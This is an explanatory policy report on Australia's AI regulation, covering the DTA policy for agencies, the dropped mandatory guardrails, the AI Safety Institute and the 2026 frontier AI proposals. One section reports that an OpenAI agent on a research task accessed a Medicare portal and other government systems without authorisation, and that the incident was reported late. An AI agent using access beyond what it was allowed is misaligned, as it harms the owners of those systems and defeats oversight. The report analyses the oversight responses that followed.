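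Other laws partly fill the gap on challenging decisions. As the department noted, agencies that use AI to make administrative decisions must still follow administrative law, which can require them to give reasons. Customers of private companies have no equivalent right.

### Would the mandatory guardrails have bound federal agencies?

The proposals paper does not state directly whether the guardrails would apply to government, but most of it suggests they would. It defines a deployer as "any individual or organisation" that supplies or uses AI to provide a product or service, with no exception for government. The department also expected the principle on legal effects to cover harmful uses by "government service providers". It listed the guardrails among the measures in a wider regulatory strategy for clarifying obligations in both the public and private sectors.

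The department proposed treating defence and national security separately, and left open whether law enforcement would get tailored duties. The guardrails would therefore probably have bound most civilian agencies. An AI Act could have bound them directly, while the other two legal routes would have worked only through existing laws that applied to an agency. The DTA policy is not a law, so those routes could not have worked through it.

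Even an AI Act might not have stopped another Robodebt, because the proposals paper uses the same definition of AI as the DTA policy.

### "Alongside" the guardrails, and an "exemplar"?

When the government released the DTA policy in August 2024, Ed Husic, then industry minister, said that it "sits alongside whole-of-economy measures", such as the mandatory guardrails and the voluntary measures for industry. He was quoted in *New policy for the use of AI in government* (2024), a release by Katy Gallagher, then finance minister. The government did intend these as parallel work, but it had not yet published either set of guardrails, and the mandatory ones never became law. The policy was also far narrower than those measures, since version 1.1 had counterparts to only part of the first guardrail and fragments of a few others.

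The government also wanted to be an "exemplar" in its use of AI, an aim it repeats in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). In September 2024 it encouraged businesses to adopt ten guardrails and required its own agencies to name an official and publish a statement. The agencies' duties were compulsory, but they were a poor model for a business trying to manage AI safely.

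The claim is more convincing for version 2.0, which the professional body ACS (2025) sees as a shift in how the government will lead by example. Agencies must now do things that the government has only recommended to business, such as assessing risks before launch. But they do not set an example on telling people about AI or letting them contest its results, the guardrails the public would notice most.

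### An example: a private insurer

Suppose a private insurer buys a tool that reads home insurance claims and decides which ones staff handle first. The tool resembles the benefit claims tool in the previous section, but the DTA policy does not apply to private companies.

Because the standard is voluntary, the insurer could ignore it without breaking any new rule, although privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law would still apply. If it chose to follow the standard, it would appoint an owner for the tool, ask the supplier about known risks and test the tool against criteria set in advance. It would also tell customers about the AI and give them a way to object. It could drop any of these steps later if they proved expensive.

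Under the mandatory rules, the insurer would first have had to decide whether the tool was high-risk. The foreign lists in the proposals paper show how uncertain that could be. The EU's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not the sorting of home claims. Canada's draft law included AI that decides the priority in which people receive services, which fits the tool much better. Under the Australian principles, the answer would probably have depended on the consequences. The tool might be low-risk if it only sent each claim to the right team, but that would be much harder to argue if it could leave a family in a flooded house for weeks.

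If the tool was high-risk, its developer would have had to test it, explain its limits to the insurer and complete the conformity assessment. The insurer would have had to train the staff overseeing it, monitor it, keep records and report serious failures to the developer. It would have had to tell claimants that AI informed decisions about them, and handle their complaints. If the insurer retrained the tool on its own past claims, the tool might have needed a new conformity assessment, and the insurer might have counted as a developer itself.

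A claimant would therefore have learned about the insurer's tool directly. Version 2.0 does not guarantee that a person claiming benefits from a federal department will be told directly about the department's tool, even though the department must assess the tool before using it.

Enforcement would have depended on the legal route chosen. ASIC might have enforced the insurer's duties under amended financial services law, but its powers might not have extended to the software company. An AI regulator could have pursued both companies.

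### The guidance that replaced the voluntary standard

On 21 October 2025, the government replaced the voluntary standard with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The centre reduced the ten guardrails to six practices, removed repetition and addressed the guidance to developers as well as deployers. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has a short version for organisations starting out and a longer one with detailed steps.

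The department describes the guidance as an "evolution" of the standard, while *Governance doesn't stand still* (Allens, 2025) says it replaces the standard. Both are fair descriptions. A table published by the National AI Centre traces how the guidance carries over all the standard's practices, so the ten headings changed more than their substance. But businesses lost the close match with the proposed mandatory rules. Following the first nine voluntary guardrails had prepared a firm for a particular proposed law, and the guidance's six practices, which are arranged differently, do so less well. The government had not yet decided whether to adopt the mandatory guardrails when it launched the guidance, and it dropped them weeks later.

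According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption*, industry had asked for clearer and simpler advice. The law firm Maddocks cites a 2025 survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. Simpler guidance may help firms that want to act and do not know how, but it gives other firms no new reason to start.

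The industry department says in its transparency statement, which ANU Cybernetics tracks, that its own use of AI aligns with the six practices in the guidance.

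## Why were mandatory guardrails dropped in 2025, and what binding rules are proposed now?

The government dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025, preferring to rely on existing laws and amend them where necessary. Less than a year later, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to government websites, it proposed different binding rules for the few companies that build the most advanced AI models. These rules are not yet law and would bind AI developers, whereas the DTA policy binds agencies that use AI.

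### How the guardrails lost ground

Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres in May 2025. The government was still undecided about the guardrails when it published its simpler guidance for business that October.

The main argument for stopping came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform. In its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that poorly designed regulation could limit that gain. It reasoned that AI often makes familiar harms, such as fraud and discrimination, easier to cause, and that existing laws already cover many of them. It therefore wanted the government to finish checking those laws for gaps and fill them, where it could, with rules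 that apply to any technology, using AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The commission wanted work on the guardrails paused until the checks were complete.

The advice concerned the order of work and left room for new rules later. It is most persuasive in fields such as medical devices, where products must already meet legal conditions before sale, and less persuasive where the law only offers redress after harm occurs. Submitters had already pointed out in 2023 that several laws had gaps, so an indefinite pause would leave known problems unresolved.

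### What the National AI Plan says

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 largely followed the commission's reasoning. It relied on existing laws to deal with AI's risks and left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, cites a Treasury review which found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones, with only "minor opportunities" to clarify the rules. The chapter also cites enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act and the criminalisation of non-consensual deepfakes. Its only promise on advanced AI is that the government would build expertise "to inform when and how to respond".

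The plan presents the government's own use of AI mainly as a way to improve services. The Australian Government's response to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2026) repeats that aim, along with building "capacity, confidence and coordination" across the public service. The DTA remained responsible for the rules for agencies. The stricter version 2.0 of its policy took effect 13 days after the plan came out, in the same month that the government abandoned the proposed rules for everyone else.

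### Are existing laws enough?

There is a good practical case for the plan's approach. Banks and insurers already answer to regulators that understand their business, and the guardrails would also have required them to decide whether each system was AI and whether it was high-risk. Laws that apply to any technology can also cover more systems. A rule on automated decisions could cover a fixed calculation like Robodebt's, which the guardrails' definition of AI would probably have missed.

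Amending laws one at a time is slow and may not reach the companies that build AI. In a July 2026 speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese came close to conceding that this approach was too piecemeal. He said the government's response had so far been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and now needed coordination.

Critics also say the plan contradicts the 2023 consultation, which is partly right. Most submitters did not think voluntary commitments were enough, but the plan relies on existing binding laws, which industry groups had asked the government to amend instead of writing new ones. The plan conflicts more sharply with the government's own conclusion in January 2024 that existing laws likely fail to prevent AI-related harm before it happens. The Treasury review dealt only with consumer law, so it does not overturn that conclusion.

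A Senate committee had also recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI in November 2024. The Australian Government replied that it would protect people through measures including "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". Such reviews would address the complaint that the law is out of date if they lead to amendments, but would still leave unclear who checks a risky system before release in fields where no law requires a check.

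### The AI Safety Institute

On 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years. According to the Australian Government's *Australia establishes new institute to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the institute would monitor and test emerging AI technologies and share information about their risks and harms. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* reported that it would start operating by early 2026, work directly with regulators and offer guidance to the public and private sectors. Kate Conroy leads the institute.

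The institute sits inside the industry department and cannot fine a company or keep a model off the market. Its influence depends on whether ministers and regulators act on what it finds. In The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said the institute would help the government identify and respond to future risks. Mark Anderson of Microsoft Australia told the same outlet independent, expert advice would be critical to effective rules. A unit of a government department can supply expertise but is less independent than an outside body. The permanent advisory body that the government funded in 2024 and later scrapped might have offered outside advice.

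Charlton also said the institute would work directly with government agencies. The clearest link so far is that Conroy sits on the AI Review Committee and can advise on cases that reach it. The DTA policy gives the institute no similar role in routine checks, because agencies send their notices and registers to the DTA. The institute also has no general power to inspect or approve what agencies do.

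### The Australian Standards for AI

Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI in the July speech, promising a framework that was "clear, consistent and mandatory". At that stage the standards were mostly about data centres. Large ones would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and limit their water use. The government also promised that companies could not train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) likewise describes significant requirements for operators of data centres and other AI infrastructure.

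Albanese said the government would not try to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia could lose investment. He argued for acting early because AI companies need Australian land and energy, and the country would lose its bargaining power once they had built there. This is a sound argument for rules on data centres, but land and energy give the government less leverage over a model that a company trains overseas.

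The government also gave two slightly different timetables. In the speech, Albanese aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. In a joint release, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, he, Ayres and Charlton expected the standards to be "legislated early next year". A bill introduced early in the year may not become law until much later.

On 15 July the government set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate the work. The department's *Office of AI* says the office will design and legislate the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia", so it has to both write rules for AI companies and attract them. The AI researcher Geoff Webb told SBS that the office was an "important initiative". David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, objected that it would have no statutory powers and called it "a single door" in the Prime Minister's office. He is right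 about its powers, but the office does not need enforcement powers to draft legislation. Under the November proposals, a separate regulator would enforce it.

A list of AI safety priorities followed on 20 July. A joint ministerial release published by the Attorney-General's Department shows how far apart they were in progress:

- **Digital duty of care:** the government would legislate to make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance.
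- **Privacy:** it was consulting on a second round of reforms.
- **Workplaces:** it would pursue AI safety through a forum with employers and unions.
- **Consumers:** it would "examine options" on risks such as retailers using surveillance to set prices.

The list also included the proposed law on automated decisions in government services. According to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026), the priorities were also meant to support safe AI adoption within government. Several continue the National AI Plan's approach of improving existing laws one at a time.

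### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website of statistics on Australia's universal health scheme, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It also reached three other systems, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the later review describe a non-public model that behaved in a way its developer had not intended while doing an internet research task.

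The direct harm appears to have been small. Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details, and the information it took is now public. OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident caused more concern, because it learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September. The government may also have been slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

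OpenAI apologised in September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in October and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Kwon also said OpenAI had introduced extra monitoring so that staff could stop training a model if it used the internet in ways it should not.

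The incident raised doubts about the plan's reliance on existing law. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not cover models trained elsewhere.

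### What the government proposed in November

The Prime Minister's department led a rapid review of the incident, and on 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. The same day, Albanese announced new safety and security rules for frontier AI companies, to be added to the Australian Standards for AI.

The government committed to less than some headlines suggested when it accepted the recommendations. The third, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, perhaps with legal protection for those who report. The model for this is Australia's existing "limited use" protection, which restricts what the government can do with information a company shares about a cyber incident.

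The eighth recommendation asks departments to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Toby Walsh wanted to go further by making the people who run AI companies criminally liable, because the companies are too wealthy for fines to deter them. Criminal liability could discourage the early reports that the fourth recommendation is meant to encourage, unless the law clearly protects companies that make them.

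Albanese's own announcement was firmer. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the standards would require companies to notify the government of incidents. The proposals, as Bot Mutiny lists them from the Guardian's report, would make companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
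- rapidly notify the government of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would give the institute's findings legal consequences for the first time. It would also add demanding work for an institute whose budget averages about A$7.5 million a year. The Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified testers would come from and how anyone would know they were capable.

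None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and it did not say how large the penalties would be when it announced the rules. The criminal offences are further off because the government has agreed only to consider them.

The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check his claim. Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, helped with the review.

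The parliamentary committee's final report came out later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It recommends a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and conditions on companies that train advanced AI in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. The committee's support may help a bill pass, but the government does not have to follow its advice.

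### How the proposals differ from the 2024 guardrails

| | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Frontier AI rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone developing or deploying high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| What brings AI within the rules | The harm a use could cause, or a model's general purpose | How advanced the model is |
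| Outside checks | Certification before release; assessor undecided | Independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
| Incidents | Share information with others in the supply chain | Rapidly notify the government |
| People affected by AI | Tell them about it and let them contest outcomes | No equivalent duty announced |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal route | A new regulator |
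| Status | Dropped in December 2025 | Announced; bill planned for 2027 |

Under the guardrails, the private insurer in the previous section might have had to tell claimants that AI was sorting their claims and let them object. The 2026 proposals would put no duty on the insurer, even if its tool ran on a frontier model. The duties would fall on the company that built the model and would cover serious risks and security, not whether the insurer treats claimants fairly.

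The new proposals, however, look better suited to an incident like the one in June. Certification under the guardrails applied to systems going on the market, but the OpenAI model was not public. It is also unclear whether the extra duties for general-purpose models would have required OpenAI to report the breach. The 2026 rules would cover development as well as release, and would require notification. But Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached them.

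Which models the law covers will depend on how it defines frontier AI. The definition in government documents, as reported by ABC News, sets no technical threshold. The frontier moves quickly, and a company needs to know before it starts training whether its model is covered. The 2024 proposals paper asked whether a threshold of computing power would help with a similar problem for general-purpose models.

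### Why the DTA policy does not reach an outside agent

The DTA policy tells agencies what to do when they use AI. In June, OpenAI's agent targeted Services Australia, which was not using it. An impact assessment covers a tool that an agency plans to adopt, and an internal register lists the tools it has, so neither would have included an outside company's unreleased model. Full compliance with the policy would have put no duty on OpenAI. An agency that buys an AI product can impose conditions on the supplier by contract, but it has no contract to rely on when it is targeted by the agent of a company it has not dealt with.

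Agencies' duty to protect their own systems comes mainly from the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for its agencies. An advisory under that framework, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warns that frontier AI makes outdated systems and known weaknesses more dangerous. In September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). These measures can make a break-in by a person or an AI agent less likely.

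The recommendations on reporting and criminal law concern the obligations developers would have to the government, and they do not amend the DTA policy. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also asked the review for advice on how agencies share information during an AI incident and how to strengthen their networks. It named the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia as partners in the work, but not the DTA.
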